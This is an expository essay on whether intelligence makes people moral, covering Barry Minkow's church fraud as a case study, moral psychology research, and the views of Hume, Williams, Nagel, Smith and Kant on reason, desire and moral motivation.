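# Intelligence, Moral Reasoning and Evolved Motivation in Human Ethics

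## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

Moral philosophers and moral psychologists ask whether people's ability to reason about right and wrong comes from their general intelligence, and whether that ability gives them good values. Philosophers have disputed both questions since Plato, who thought that anyone who truly knew the good would pursue it. In the twentieth century, psychologists began to test moral reasoning and compare it with conduct. Evolutionary biologists also ask how a species that makes moral judgements came to exist. People on different sides often use the same words for different things, so some of the disagreement goes away once the words are clear.

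### The case of Barry Minkow

Barry Minkow founded a carpet-cleaning company in California at 16 and took it public at 20. Most of its reported business did not exist. In December 1988 a court convicted him of defrauding investors, and he spent about seven and a half years in prison, where he became an active Christian. By 1997 he was pastor of a church in San Diego. He also set up a firm that investigated corporate fraud, and he seemed to be good at it. Time's *Scambuster Inc* described him lecturing to agents at the FBI's training centre, and quoted a lawyer who had prosecuted him as saying that Minkow had recovered far more fraud than he ever committed.

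Minkow's advice was sound. O'Sullivan (2004), in *Former US Con Man Now Educates Public, Law Enforcement About Fraudulent Practices*, reported that Minkow told accountants to look for a chief executive who is "accountable to no one" and can bypass the company's internal controls. Minkow also explained that people talk themselves into fraud by telling themselves that nobody will get hurt and that they will pay the money back. He mentioned in passing that he did not handle the money at his church.

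By then he had been stealing from the church for about three years, judging by dates a prosecutor gave the Times of San Diego (2014). He opened bank accounts in his own name, took out loans against the church's existing loans and took money from the Sunday collection. The U.S. Attorney's Office, in *Notorious Conman-Turned-Pastor Barry Minkow Sentenced To Five Years In Prison*, put the total above $3 million. That included $75,000 that a widower gave in memory of his wife, for a hospital in Sudan that did not exist. Minkow had comforted the family through her illness.

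Minkow's case is useful because he plainly had some of what people hope intelligence will bring, and it didn't help his parishioners. But it is a single, extreme case, so it isn't evidence of how often clever people behave badly.

### Four claims in one

Someone who says that intelligence makes people moral is usually making four claims at once:

1. Intelligence supplies the capacity for moral reasoning.
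2. Using that capacity leads to correct moral judgements.
3. Those judgements motivate the person who makes them.
4. The motive prevails in what the person does.

*Moral reasoning* is working out what is right or wrong by weighing considerations, drawing inferences and checking for consistency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Moral Reasoning* (2003) treats it as explicit thinking that aims at a well-supported answer to a definite question. One of its examples is a student in occupied Paris who asked Jean-Paul Sartre whether to stay with his mother or leave to join the Free French, a question Sartre doubted reasoning could settle. A *moral judgement* is the verdict that an act, person or policy is right, wrong, good or bad, whether it was reached quickly or after long thought. *Moral motivation* is being moved to act by such a verdict or by concern for others. Since concern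 for others can be enough to move someone to act, a kind person may behave well without much reasoning.

Minkow's lectures are good evidence that he could reason about fraud and that he reached correct verdicts about other people's. They don't show what happened in his own case. He may have felt no motivation to be honest, felt it but overridden it, or decided that his own thefts were somehow different.

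People can fail at each of these points, including the first. In their research review *Intelligence and Moral Development*, Fair and Fasko (2025) cite a study of patients whose prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, was damaged before they were 16 months old. Their language and intelligence were normal, but they never learned social conventions or moral rules. They shoplifted, behaved in sexually aggressive ways and did not respond to punishment. Such cases suggest that the capacity needs something besides general intelligence, though bad behaviour is only a rough guide to what a person can reason about.

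Someone capable of moral reasoning may also never start, because he doesn't see the situation as a moral matter. Van den Berg, Kroesen and Chorus (2022), in *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior*, give the example of a passer-by who encounters a girl screaming. Her friends may be teasing her, or bullies may be harassing her. If the passer-by assumes it is her friends, he sees no moral question to consider.

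When people do reason, they often reason badly. Their judgments about hypothetical cases change with the order in which the cases are presented, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites work that found such lapses in professional philosophers too. Fair and Fasko retell the more everyday case of Mac, a young man in a juvenile corrections centre who swore at a staff member when she tried to inspect his bag, as the rules required. The bag held irreplaceable photographs of his grandmother. He had good reason to protect them, but he assumed without grounds that the staff member would take them away, and he did not consider her side, which his peers in a discussion group later pointed out.

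A correct moral judgement may not motivate the person who makes it. A person in a deep depression can judge that she ought to visit a sick friend and feel no inclination to go. Philosophers also argue about the *amoralist*, who appears to make moral judgements but is indifferent to them, and about whether psychopaths are real examples.

A person can also have a motive and fail to act on it. Philosophers speak of *weakness of will* when someone freely acts against his own judgement of what would be best. Socrates denied that this was possible, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* notes. Yet many students cheat while believing it wrong, and these seem to be cases of it. Stephens (2018), in *Bridging the Divide*, surveyed 380 American secondary students and compared several models of how judgement connects with cheating. In the model that fit best, excuses explained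 part of the connection. Students who saw cheating as morally wrong were less ready to explain away their own responsibility, and those less ready to explain it away cheated less. In an earlier study that Stephens cites, 61% of the undergraduates who admitted cheating blamed other people or the circumstances. Minkow's "we're going to pay it back anyway" is a similar excuse. Stephens surveyed the students at a single time, so the results cannot show whether the excuses came before or after the cheating.

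Stephens tested a model by the psychologist James Rest that closely resembles the four claims. Rest divided moral functioning into sensitivity to the moral side of a situation, judgement, motivation, and carrying the action through. He asked what has to happen in a person's mind for them to behave morally. That question is separate from where the capacity to judge comes from and what would make a judgement correct, which are the questions philosophers disagree about most.

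General moral values, such as how much people care about fairness or loyalty, only weakly predict particular moral behaviours. In the earlier research that van den Berg and colleagues reviewed, the two correlated at no more than about 0.2 to 0.3, which accounts for 4 to 9% of the variation in behaviour. Their own three studies, which relied on self-reports, also found that values predicted behaviour weakly. They attribute much of this to context, though others might suspect hypocrisy. For example, a civil servant who ranks fairness above loyalty may refuse to bend the rules for a friend, but if that friend and a stranger were both drowning, may save the friend without tossing a coin to decide.

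### Narrow and broad intelligence

*Defining intelligence* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024) recounts that two psychologists asked two dozen experts what intelligence is and got two dozen definitions. Most of the well-known definitions are narrow, meaning that they don't mention morality. A statement signed by 52 professors lists abilities such as reasoning, planning, solving problems and learning quickly. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Gignac and Szodorai prefer to define it as a person's maximal capacity to achieve a new goal by perceiving and thinking.

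Their definition of intelligence concerns what a person can do at best, but people do not always do their best. Measured intelligence has a correlation of only about 0.45 with how much someone typically engages in intellectual activity. A capacity for moral reasoning could also go unused. They also hold that a valid intelligence test needs correct answers that are widely agreed on. Many moral questions would not meet that condition, so a high score cannot by itself show that someone answers them correctly.

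Fair and Fasko quote a broad definition under which intelligence shows itself by "leading to the right instead of the wrong answer". They suggest that whatever helps people find better answers in ethics would count towards both their intelligence and their moral development.

Whether intelligence leads to correct moral judgements depends partly on how intelligence is defined. On a broad definition that covers ethics, a person who gets moral questions wrong is to that extent less intelligent. Intelligence then leads to correct moral judgements by definition, but we learn nothing from this about people who do well on tests. On a narrow definition, the claim could easily be false, and a brilliant person could hold appalling moral views. If one person says that a truly intelligent being would see that cruelty is wrong, and another replies that plenty of clever people have been cruel, both may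 be right, in different senses of the word. Even the broad definition covers only whether a person gets moral questions right, as Minkow often did, and not whether they act accordingly.

This report uses *intelligence* in the narrow sense because that leaves more to find out. The word means the general ability to learn, reason and solve problems or, when the report discusses a particular study, whatever that study's tests measured.

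Defining intelligence in terms of reaching goals also raises questions about the goals themselves. *Instrumental rationality* is choosing effective means to the ends one already has. A *final end* is something a person wants for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. Minkow used church money to pay for a film about his life and insisted on starring in it. Looking back on his first fraud, he told Time that "money brought respect, and it was like a narcotic". If so, the money was a means and respect was perhaps the final end, which his methods served well for years. Whether we can also use reason to criticize a final end is a separate question. So is the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final end.

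Philosophers also disagree about whether moral reasoning has a structure of its own. On one reading of Aristotle, virtuous and vicious people reason in the same way and differ only in what they pursue. Immanuel Kant thought that prudence aims at one's own happiness, while moral reasoning means asking whether everyone could act on the same principle.

### Whether a judgement has to motivate

Suppose that Minkow felt nothing at all when he told audiences that fraud was wrong. Did he really judge it wrong? *Motivational internalism* is the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act right necessarily has some motive to do it, though a stronger desire can outweigh that motive. Unless depression or something like it had deadened his motive, an internalist would say that Minkow did not judge fraud wrong. He was either insincere or had not grasped what the word means, like a criminal who tells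 the judge that he knows he did "wrong" because he hopes for a lighter sentence. *Motivational externalism* is the view that a moral judgement moves a person only if they also have some separate desire, such as a desire to be good. Judgement and motive usually go together because most people have such a desire, but an externalist can accept that Minkow judged fraud wrong and did not care. If internalism is true, the claim that moral judgements motivate needs little further support, and the question becomes who has really made one. Neither view guarantees good conduct. Plato, as the philosopher J. L. Mackie read him, held that knowledge of the good overrules every contrary inclination, but contemporary philosophers uniformly reject that guarantee, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006).

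### Two senses of "morality"

*Morality* (Barrett, 2026) distinguishes what is good or bad from what people consider good or bad. In the empirical sense, "morality" refers to facts about human behaviour. People make moral judgements, feel guilt and sympathy, and follow codes that vary from place to place. In the normative sense, it refers to how people ought to live. An anthropologist could describe the moral code of a slave-owning society accurately and completely without addressing whether slavery was wrong.

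Of the four claims, the one about correct judgements needs the normative sense. *Moral realism*, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or feels about them, is one account of what makes a judgement correct. The other three claims are mostly about how minds work, although internalists think the link between judgement and motive depends partly on what the words mean.

The two senses are connected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* points out that if there are moral truths and people can grasp them, that may partly explain why people hold the moral beliefs they do. Belief in equal human dignity might be an example. A scientist who explains that belief entirely by evolution and brain activity has assumed, perhaps without noticing, that nobody came to hold it by seeing that it is true.

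### Terms from evolutionary biology

An *adaptation* is a trait that spread by natural selection because of its effects on survival and reproduction. A *by-product* is a trait that came along with an adaptation but that selection did not favour for its own effects. The redness of blood is a standard example, because selection favoured a molecule that carries oxygen and that molecule happens to be red. The capacity for moral judgement could be either. It may have spread because it helped early humans to cooperate, or it may be only a by-product of the capacity for reflection, which selection favoured for other reasons.

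That leaves open where particular moral beliefs come from. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the capacity could be an adaptation while people work out some moral beliefs independently, much as they do in physics. It could also be a by-product, with moral beliefs strongly influenced by evolved emotions such as partiality for one's own family.

"Altruism" also has two meanings. *Biological altruism* is raising another's reproductive success while lowering one's own, and it requires no motive. A worker bee that dies stinging an intruder is a biological altruist. *Psychological altruism* is caring about another's welfare for that other's sake. Someone who sits with a dying stranger may be a psychological altruist, though nothing she does will affect how many descendants the stranger leaves. Outward behaviour is weak evidence of psychological altruism. The widower told the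 court that Minkow had been "so adept at showing care and concern", and that all of it was a lie.

### Four positions

Philosophers and scientists have given four main accounts of how these things fit together.

- Reason only serves desires: it finds means and corrects factual mistakes, but what a person ultimately cares about comes from elsewhere, as David Hume argued.
- Reason itself requires morality: anyone who reasons consistently about what to do is thereby committed to moral principles, as Kant argued.
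- Intelligence discovers moral truth: some moral claims are true independently of what anyone wants, and a capable enough mind can come to know them.
- Morality grew from evolved social instincts: sympathy, attachment and a readiness to cooperate came first, and intelligence built moral codes on top of them, as Charles Darwin proposed.

A person can hold more than one of these views. Many who follow Hume accept Darwin's explanation of where the desires came from, and someone who believes in moral truths can accept that evolution produced the minds that discover them. Hume and Kant are harder to combine, because they disagree about whether reason alone can give anyone an end.

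## The view that reason only serves desires

People often describe a moral struggle as a fight between reason and passion, and think that reason ought to win. Mattey, in notes on David Hume's *Of the influencing motives of the will*, traces this picture back at least to Plato's *Republic*. Hume thought that most moral philosophy rested on this picture and that the picture was wrong. In that section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he set out to prove that reason alone never moves anyone to act, and that it never opposes a passion. By "passion" he meant desires and emotions of every kind, including mild ones. If Hume was right, intelligence helps people get what they want but cannot by itself give them any desires.

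### Hume's argument

Hume divides reasoning into demonstrative reasoning, which concerns relations between ideas, as in mathematics, and probable reasoning, which concerns matters of fact, above all causes and effects. He doubts that anyone will claim that demonstrative reasoning alone causes action. A merchant adds up his accounts with someone because he wants to know what sum will pay the debt, so the arithmetic affects his conduct only by helping him judge causes and effects. Whether reason alone can move people to act therefore depends on probable reasoning.

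Reasoning about causes changes what people do, but Hume thinks the impulse to act starts with a feeling. Someone who expects pleasure or pain from a thing feels drawn to it or averse to it, and the feeling spreads to whatever would bring the thing about or prevent it. Reasoning is how the person finds out what that is. Someone with a headache who learns that the corner shop sells aspirin will go in, while someone with no use for aspirin can learn the same fact and walk past.

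Hume also argues that reason can't hold a passion back. He says that only a contrary impulse can stop an impulse. If reasoning could supply that contrary impulse, it could also produce an action by itself when no passion stood in the way, and he has just argued that it can't. So if a man feels like hitting someone and doesn't, another passion must have stopped him, perhaps pity or fear of the police. Hume then writes that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

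Hume's step from "cannot produce" to "cannot oppose" looks sound, but it depends on the premise that reason alone cannot produce a motive. His argument for that premise assumes that he has listed everything reasoning does. Opponents who think that people also reason about what is worth wanting will say that his list is incomplete.

Hume has a second argument, which depends less directly on the list. A belief represents the world as being a certain way, and is false if the world isn't that way, but a passion, he says, represents nothing. His being angry no more refers to anything else than his being thirsty or more than five feet tall does. Since only something that represents can be true or false, a passion can't be false, and it can't contradict anything people discover by reasoning.

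Hume's comparison of anger with height is hard to accept, because people are usually angry at someone about something, whereas height isn't about anything. His followers have mostly tried to explain why desires can't be false while accepting that they are about something.

Hume does allow two senses in which people may call a passion "unreasonable":

- It rests on a belief in something that doesn't exist, as when someone is terrified of a burglar and the noise was the cat.
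- It leads the person to choose means that won't achieve the end.

In both cases, Hume says, the fault is strictly in the judgement, not the passion. Once the person sees the mistake, the passion gives way without a struggle. In his example, he longs for a fruit he thinks delicious, but the longing stops when someone convinces him that it tastes bad.

Hume holds that a preference involving no such mistake is not contrary to reason, however strange it is. His examples are preferring the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger, choosing one's own ruin to spare a stranger a slight unease, and preferring what one admits is one's lesser good. He isn't recommending these preferences. Something may be wrong with a person who has them, but he claims it isn't a failure of reasoning. Derek Parfit later responded with cases of desires that seem irrational in themselves.

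### Calm passions

Hume says that reason cannot overrule desire, but most people have felt as if it did. For example, someone might feel this when she refuses a third drink because she has to be up at six. Hume's explanation is that some desires are so calm that we hardly feel them and know them mainly by their effects. Reasoning also involves little feeling, so we mistake these calm desires for reason.

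Hume counts two sorts of desire as calm passions: instincts, such as benevolence, resentment, love of life and kindness to children, and a general appetite for what is good and aversion to what is bad. A calm passion can still be strong. He describes strength of mind as the habit of letting calm passions prevail over violent ones, and observes that nobody manages this every time. On his view, the woman who refuses the drink has two desires and acts on the calmer one.

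This is a plausible account of a good deal of self-control, but it is suspiciously convenient. Whenever reason seems to defeat desire, a Humean can say that a quiet desire was at work, and the action it is supposed to explain may be the only evidence for it. The explanation is better when there is independent evidence of the desire, such as the woman also setting two alarms and ordering a taxi for eleven because she wants to be fresh in the morning.

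### Why Hume thought morality cannot come from reason alone

Hume, in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a later section of the *Treatise*, turns this theory of action into a theory of morality. The argument is short:

1. Moral judgements influence what people feel and do.
2. Reason alone has no such influence.
3. So moral judgements are not conclusions of reason alone.

He bases the first premise on common experience. People hold back from acts they think unjust and do others because they think them obligatory. If morality had no such influence, there would be no point in working so hard to teach it.

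Hume supports the conclusion by asking what kind of mistake a wrongdoer could be making. A man might wrongly think a distant fruit is delicious, then choose a way of reaching it that won't work. Hume argues that reasoning can contribute only these two kinds of error, and that a man who makes both deserves sympathy rather than blame. The wrongdoer might instead be mistaken about what is right, but there must already be a right and wrong for him to be mistaken about, so his mistake can't be the source of wrongness.

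Hume also gives the example of an oak whose acorn grows into a sapling that overtops and kills it. He says that all the relations present when a child murders a parent are present here too, yet nobody blames the sapling. He concludes that someone who only traced the relations would miss what is wrong with the murder, which we find only when we notice our own feeling of disapproval. The obvious objection is that the child chose to kill and the sapling didn't. Hume replies that a choice is just a different cause of the same relations. That reply seems inadequate, since people investigate whether a killer meant to kill when they want to know how wrong the killing was.

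The main argument also needs a strong version of its first premise, on which moral judgements motivate people by themselves and don't just usually accompany motives. A motivational externalist will deny this. People could work out by reasoning that fraud is wrong, and a separate desire to be decent could then supply the motive. So someone can accept everything Hume says about action and still think that people discover what is right by using intelligence. Hume himself wrote that "'tis one thing to know virtue, and another to conform the will to it."

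### A worked example

Suppose someone finds a wallet with $200 in it. If she keeps it, there is a 5% chance that she will have to pay a $1,000 fine, so the expected cost of the fine is $50. If she counts only her own money, she keeps the wallet, because keeping it is worth $200 minus $50, or $150, and returning it is worth nothing.

Another finder also counts the owner's $200 loss in full. For her, keeping the wallet is worth $150 minus $200, or minus $50, so she returns it. She chooses differently from the first finder because she also cares about the owner's loss, not because she uses the evidence better or calculates more accurately.

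If both become clever enough at stealing to cut the risk of a fine to 1%, the expected fine falls to $10. Keeping the wallet is then worth $190 to the first and minus $10 to the second, and neither changes her choice.

It would be wrong to conclude that cleverness never affects how honestly people behave. Take a third finder, who counts the owner's loss at 80% of its value, or $160:

| What the finder counts | Keeping it, 5% risk | Keeping it, 1% risk |
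|---|---:|---:|
| Only her own money | +$150 | +$190 |
| The owner's loss at 80% | −$10 | +$30 |
| The owner's loss in full | −$50 | −$10 |

The third finder returns the wallet when the risk is 5% and keeps it when the risk is 1%. She cares about the owner just as much as before, but she is less likely to be caught. Information can also improve conduct without improving motives. If the purely selfish finder learns that the real risk is 25%, she hands the wallet in because keeping it is worth minus $50 to her. On Hume's view, intelligence can change conduct a great deal, but whether it makes conduct better or worse depends on what the person already cares about and on the circumstances.

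The sums follow modern decision theory, which covers how desires should fit together in more detail than Hume did. MacIntosh (2001), in *Prudence and the Reasons of Rational Persons*, explains that a person's preferences can guide her choices only if they have a certain structure. If she prefers A to B and also B to A, for example, they can't guide her choice between the two. This requirement gives a Humean some grounds for criticizing a muddled set of desires, but none for criticizing the first finder, whose desires are perfectly orderly.

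### Direction of fit

The best-known modern defence of Hume's theory of action is Michael Smith's *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987). It keeps Hume's contrast between beliefs and desires but drops his odd claim that desires are not about anything.

Suppose one person believes there is milk in the fridge and another wants there to be. When they open the door and see none, the first stops believing it, while the second still wants milk and goes out to buy some. Philosophers say that the two states have opposite *directions of fit*, meaning that beliefs should fit the world, while desires make people change the world to fit them. On Smith's account of this difference, a belief that something is so tends to disappear when the person perceives that it isn't, whereas a desire that it be so tends to persist and disposes the person to bring it about.

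The argument is that having a reason that moves you means, among other things, having a goal. Having a goal means being in a state that the world has to fit, and that state is a desire. So every reason that moves someone includes a desire, together with a belief that the action would help to satisfy it.

Smith thought it incoherent for a single state to have both directions of fit, because it would tend both to vanish and to persist when the person perceived that its content was false. Bromwich (2009), in *Clearing conceptual space for cognitivist motivational internalism*, replies that this follows only if the state has the same content in both roles. Someone who believes that adultery is wrong would give up the belief if she met a decisive reason against it, but the belief disposes her to be faithful, not to make adultery wrong. So the same belief could respond to evidence about one thing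 and motivate her to do another.

Bromwich seems to be right that the idea is coherent. Smith also objects that depression can remove people's motives while leaving their moral outlook intact, which couldn't happen if the outlook and the motive were a single state. Bromwich answers that clinical depression also affects how people think, so it isn't clear that their outlook stays intact. The definition is disputed too. Gregory (2012), in *Changing Direction on Direction of Fit*, argues that we should define the two directions in normative terms, not by what beliefs and desires tend to do. The milk example shows a real difference between believing and wanting, but it doesn't rule out a belief that also motivates.

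### Williams on reasons and existing motives

The natural reason to give the selfish finder for returning the wallet is that it belongs to somebody else. Is that a reason for *her* if she doesn't care? Bernard Williams, in *Internal and external reasons* (1981), distinguished two readings of the claim that a person has a reason to do something. On the internal reading, the claim is true only if doing it would serve a motive she has, or one she could reach by deliberating from her existing motives. On the external reading, it can be true whatever her motives are. Williams thought that external claims were false, incoherent, or a misleading way of saying something else.

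His broad idea of a motive included loyalties, personal projects, habits of emotional reaction and ways of evaluating things, none of which has to be selfish. People can also be wrong about their own reasons. For example, a man who wants a gin and tonic mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin, and wrongly thinks he has a reason to mix it with tonic and drink it.

Williams's argument against external reasons uses Owen Wingrave, a character in a Henry James story. Owen's family insist that he should join the army because his male ancestors were all soldiers, but he hates everything about military life. If there really is a reason for him to join, it existed while he had no inclination to enlist, so it can't by itself explain his enlisting if he ever does. His coming to *believe* in the reason might explain it. But if Owen believes that family honour is a reason to fight, then family honour can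 already motivate him, so he has an internal reason.

The remaining question is how Owen could come to believe it. A stirring speech might persuade him, but a defender of external reasons must hold that he would acquire the motive if he deliberated correctly, whatever motives he started with. Williams replies that Owen would have no motive to deliberate from, and that if he did have one, the reason would have been internal from the start.

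This is a strong challenge but not a refutation, because it assumes that sound practical reasoning has to start from an existing motive, which the other side denies. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Williams, Bernard Arthur Owen (1929–2003)* (1998) contrasts Williams with Kant, who thought that knowing an action to be right supplies a reason by itself. Williams held that his opponents had to explain why a person who ignores an external reason is irrational. He was happy to call such a person cruel or selfish, but he didn't think her fault was usually irrationality.

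### How deliberation changes what people want

Williams thought that reasoning does more than find means. Someone who wants an entertaining evening has to decide what would count as one, and a concert would be the entertaining evening itself, not a means to it like the bus ride there. People also work out how to fit several aims together, perhaps by doing one first, and which aim matters more to them when they can't have both. Imagining something more fully can also create a desire or remove one. A man may long for a house in the country until he pictures the drive to work in February, and lose the desire without discovering that he had any facts wrong.

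The claim that reason only serves desires is believable only if read loosely. Deliberation can add and remove ends, but the account is still Humean because each change begins from something the person already cares about. If the selfish finder pictures the owner searching his pockets at the till, she may find that it bothers her. Williams could then say that she had a reason to return the wallet before she thought about it. He accepted that there is no fixed boundary between rational thought and something more like conversion. This makes his position more realistic but also harder to test, because a Humean can nearly always find some earlier motive that a new one could have grown from.

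People's existing ends can even give them reason to replace those ends. MacIntosh describes a prisoner who cares only about getting out sooner, but other people will help him only if he comes to care more about keeping agreements. His selfish aim then gives him reason to become someone who will keep agreements even when breaking them would get him out sooner.

But the argument works only where other people respond to what he really values. If they would help a good actor just as much, his original aim gives him no reason to change. Barry Minkow, the pastor who stole from his own church, was a good enough actor to keep his congregation's trust for years.

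### Nagel on prudence

The philosopher Philippa Foot gave the example of a man who goes shopping today because otherwise he will be hungry tomorrow. He isn't hungry now, so if some present desire must explain the trip, it is unclear what that desire is. Foot was defending an argument that Thomas Nagel made in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970).

Nagel distinguished *unmotivated* desires, such as hunger, which come over people, from *motivated* ones, which people have for a reason. Adrian Piper's chapter *Nagel's Internalism* gives the example of someone who wants to take the law school admission test. Her desire to go to law school and her belief that the test is the way to get in explain why she takes it. Saying that she also wants to take the test adds nothing to the explanation.

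Some desires depend on an earlier desire, but Nagel suggested that others don't. Someone may go shopping because he sees that he will be hungry tomorrow. We can truly say that he wants to avoid that hunger, but only because the thought of it moved him. The desire needn't have been a cause of his going.

Nagel also thought that the desire theory had absurd results. If only present desires give reasons, a woman who knows that she will want to speak Italian on next year's holiday may have no reason to start learning it now. She might even have reason to do something today that she knows she will have reason to undo tomorrow. Nagel held that her reasons are timeless, so next year's holiday gives her a reason to start learning now, whatever she wants at the moment. He thought that people who ignore their own future treat their future selves as less real than their present ones, and that people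 who ignore others make a parallel mistake. If prudence needs no prior desire, perhaps altruism needs none either, and selfish people are making an error of reason.

Pigden's *A Niggle at Nagel* attacks the first part of the argument with an analogy. If John is a son, it follows from the meaning of the word that he has or had parents, but his parents still played a causal role in producing him. Similarly, even if the fact that the shopper acts on his belief implies that he wants to avoid hunger, that desire may still be one of the causes of his action.

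According to Pigden, having such a desire means being disposed to act on it in many different ways. Someone who really wants to avoid hunger tomorrow will try another shop if the first is shut, and will probably accept a casserole if a neighbour offers one. Pigden allows that a man could in principle go to the shop because of his belief about tomorrow and have no tendency to do any of these other things, but such a man would be very odd.

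This reply refutes Nagel's argument that we attribute the desire to someone only because they acted. It doesn't prove that a separate desire is always present and helps cause the action. To support that claim, Humeans need their theory to explain behaviour better overall.

MacIntosh answers the supposed absurdities by arguing that a rational person's present preferences limit how far her later ones can depart from them, so the worst conflicts don't arise. Where some conflict remains, MacIntosh holds that demanding more prudence would disrespect the reasons she has now. Hume's simpler answer is that most people have a calm desire for their future good, which is why they shop ahead and learn Italian. Someone who lacked this desire would be unusual and would probably end up badly off, but he wouldn't be unreasonable. Many people can accept that indifference to strangers isn't unreasonable, but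 find it much harder to accept the same about indifference to themselves next year.

### Can a belief about what one ought to do create a desire?

A woman has never given much thought to the old man next door. She learns that he is lonely, concludes that she ought to visit him, and finds that she wants to. Her conclusion seems to have produced a new desire.

In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) defends Hume's view that every action comes from a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. But he rejects the claim that only a factual mistake can make a desire unreasonable, and thinks that even our desires for things for their own sake can be criticised. He argues that someone who comes to believe that a thing is desirable but doesn't come to desire it is incoherent, so people who try to think coherently will tend to change their desires as they change their minds. He links this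 to a suggestion by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson that a belief is correct if it is true and a desire for something is correct if the thing is desirable, so evidence that it is desirable is a reason to want it.

Neil Sinhababu defends a stricter position, which adds a principle called "Desire Out? Desire In!" to the usual Humean account of action. Under this principle, reasoning can lead to a new desire only if a desire was among its starting points. On this view, the woman already wanted to do what is right, or at least disliked the thought of people being lonely, and her reasoning attached that concern to her neighbour. Sinhababu's thesis, *A treatise of humean nature*, argues that this view explains deliberation better than opponents' theories do, even in the cases they raise against Hume.

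The two views make different predictions about someone who has no such concern to begin with. If Smith is right, she could reason her way to believing she ought to visit and, if she is coherent, begin to want to, whereas if Sinhababu is right, she would reach the same belief but feel no desire to visit. Almost everyone has at least a faint wish to do the right thing, so ordinary cases like the neighbour's fit both accounts.

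Another difficulty for Smith's view is that people's beliefs about what is desirable may differ, even if their desires follow those beliefs. In *The Moral Problem* (1994) he argued that ideal reasoners would end up agreeing, but he now says the argument failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who each study the other's premises and find satisfactory grounds for rejecting them. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total welfare, and Shcanlon a contractualist, who wants people to live by principles they can justify to one another. To say which of them had reasoned from credible premises, we would already need to know what is desirable, which their reasoning was supposed to tell us. Smith has since tried to derive moral requirements from what it is to be an agent at all, a kind of argument he associates with Kant.

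## The view that reason itself requires morality

Immanuel Kant, unlike Hume, thought that reason alone could establish a moral law that binds anyone who can reason about what to do, whatever that person wants. The law comes from the person's own reason, not from God, the state or a feeling. Several modern philosophers have tried to reach a similar conclusion with different arguments.

### A law that a person gives herself

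In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant observes that everything in nature behaves according to laws, but only a rational being can act on its idea of a law. A stone falls without knowing anything about gravity, whereas a woman can adopt a rule, such as never lending money to her brother, and act on it. Kant calls such a personal rule a *maxim* and the ability to act on principles the *will*.

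He sorts the rules that reason gives people into three kinds:

- Rules of skill tell people how to reach an end that they may or may not have. Judged only as rules of skill, a doctor's instructions for curing a patient and a poisoner's for killing him are equally good.
- Counsels of prudence tell people how to be happy, which Kant thinks everyone wants. They are only advice, because nobody can say exactly what would make him happy. A man who gets the wealth he wants may find that it brings him worry and envy.
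- Moral commands tell people what to do whatever their ends are.

Hume had room for skill and prudence. The dispute is about commands that apply whatever a person wants, which Kant calls *categorical*.

Kant thinks he can work out what a categorical imperative requires from the idea of one alone. Because it applies whatever a person wants, it can't depend on her goals. He argues that this leaves only the requirement that her maxim be fit to serve as a law for everyone. So there is a single categorical imperative: act only on a maxim that you can at the same time will to become a universal law.

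Kant also thinks a free will must have this law. If something outside a woman's will determined her choices, she wouldn't be free, and Kant counts her desires as outside her will. But if she had no principle, she would be choosing for no reason. Her will therefore has to give itself a law, which is what Kant means by *autonomy*.

### The lying promise

A man needs money. He knows that he can't repay a loan, and that nobody will lend to him unless he promises to. Kant's test goes like this:

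1. The man states his maxim: when I am short of money, I will borrow it and promise to repay, though I know I never will.
2. He imagines the maxim as a law of nature, so that everyone who is short of money does the same.
3. He asks what would happen to his plan in that world. Nobody there would believe a promise to repay, and lenders would laugh at it.
4. He asks whether he can will both his plan and that world. He can't, because he plans to get money by promising, and in that world a promise would get him nothing.

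Kant objects to lying promises because their maxim would defeat itself if it became a law. His objection is not that a world full of liars would be unpleasant, and he even allows that a lying promise may sometimes benefit the person who makes it.

Commentators disagree about what kind of contradiction this is. The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard distinguishes three readings. On the logical reading, a world where everyone makes lying promises is inconceivable, because without trust there would be no promises to break. On the teleological reading, the maxim conflicts with some natural purpose, or with a harmonious system of purposes. On the practical reading, which she prefers, the liar would defeat his own aim. *About the Groundwork* identifies this aim as getting the money he needs to escape his difficulty. The practical reading seems to fit this example best, because it explains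 why the liar himself can't will the law.

Other maxims fail for a different reason. Suppose a man who is doing well decides never to help anyone. Kant admits that the human race could survive if this were a universal law, but says the man can't will it to be one, because he will sometimes need help himself.

According to Kant, a wrongdoer such as a liar doesn't want his maxim to become a universal law. He wants everyone else to follow the opposite rule while he makes an exception for himself. Kant says that there is "actually no contradiction here", only a desire opposed to what reason requires. The contradiction would appear if he judged his conduct purely from the standpoint of reason. The test is therefore good at identifying people who rely on a rule while breaking it. For example, Barry Minkow could steal from the Sunday collection because his congregation was used to pastors who did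 not steal.

The result also depends on how someone words the maxim. If the liar's maxim mentions his own name and next Tuesday's date, everyone could adopt it and lenders would go on trusting people. Kantians reply that the test applies to the principle he is really acting on, and that his name and the date play no part in it. This reply is sensible, but it means the test is useful only if people are honest about their reasons.

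### Respect without a prior desire

Hume would ask what moves a person to obey the moral law once she has found it. Kant answers that *respect* does. He agrees that respect is a feeling, but says that reason produces it. On his account, recognising that the law binds her humbles her self-love and moves her to act. She doesn't need to have wanted to obey the law beforehand, because the feeling comes from recognising it.

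Kant illustrates this with a man who enjoys helping others until his own grief destroys all his sympathy for them. He helps them anyway, because he ought to. Kant thinks the man's help has real moral worth only now. Kant contrasts him with a shopkeeper who charges a child the same price as anyone else because a reputation for fairness is good for trade.

A Humean can say that the grieving man still has a calm desire to do his duty. Watching him won't settle the matter, since Kant admits that no example can prove that someone acted from the moral law alone. A hidden fear or hope might always have played a part. Each side can describe the same conduct in its own terms, but they disagree about whether recognising a reason can come before the desire.

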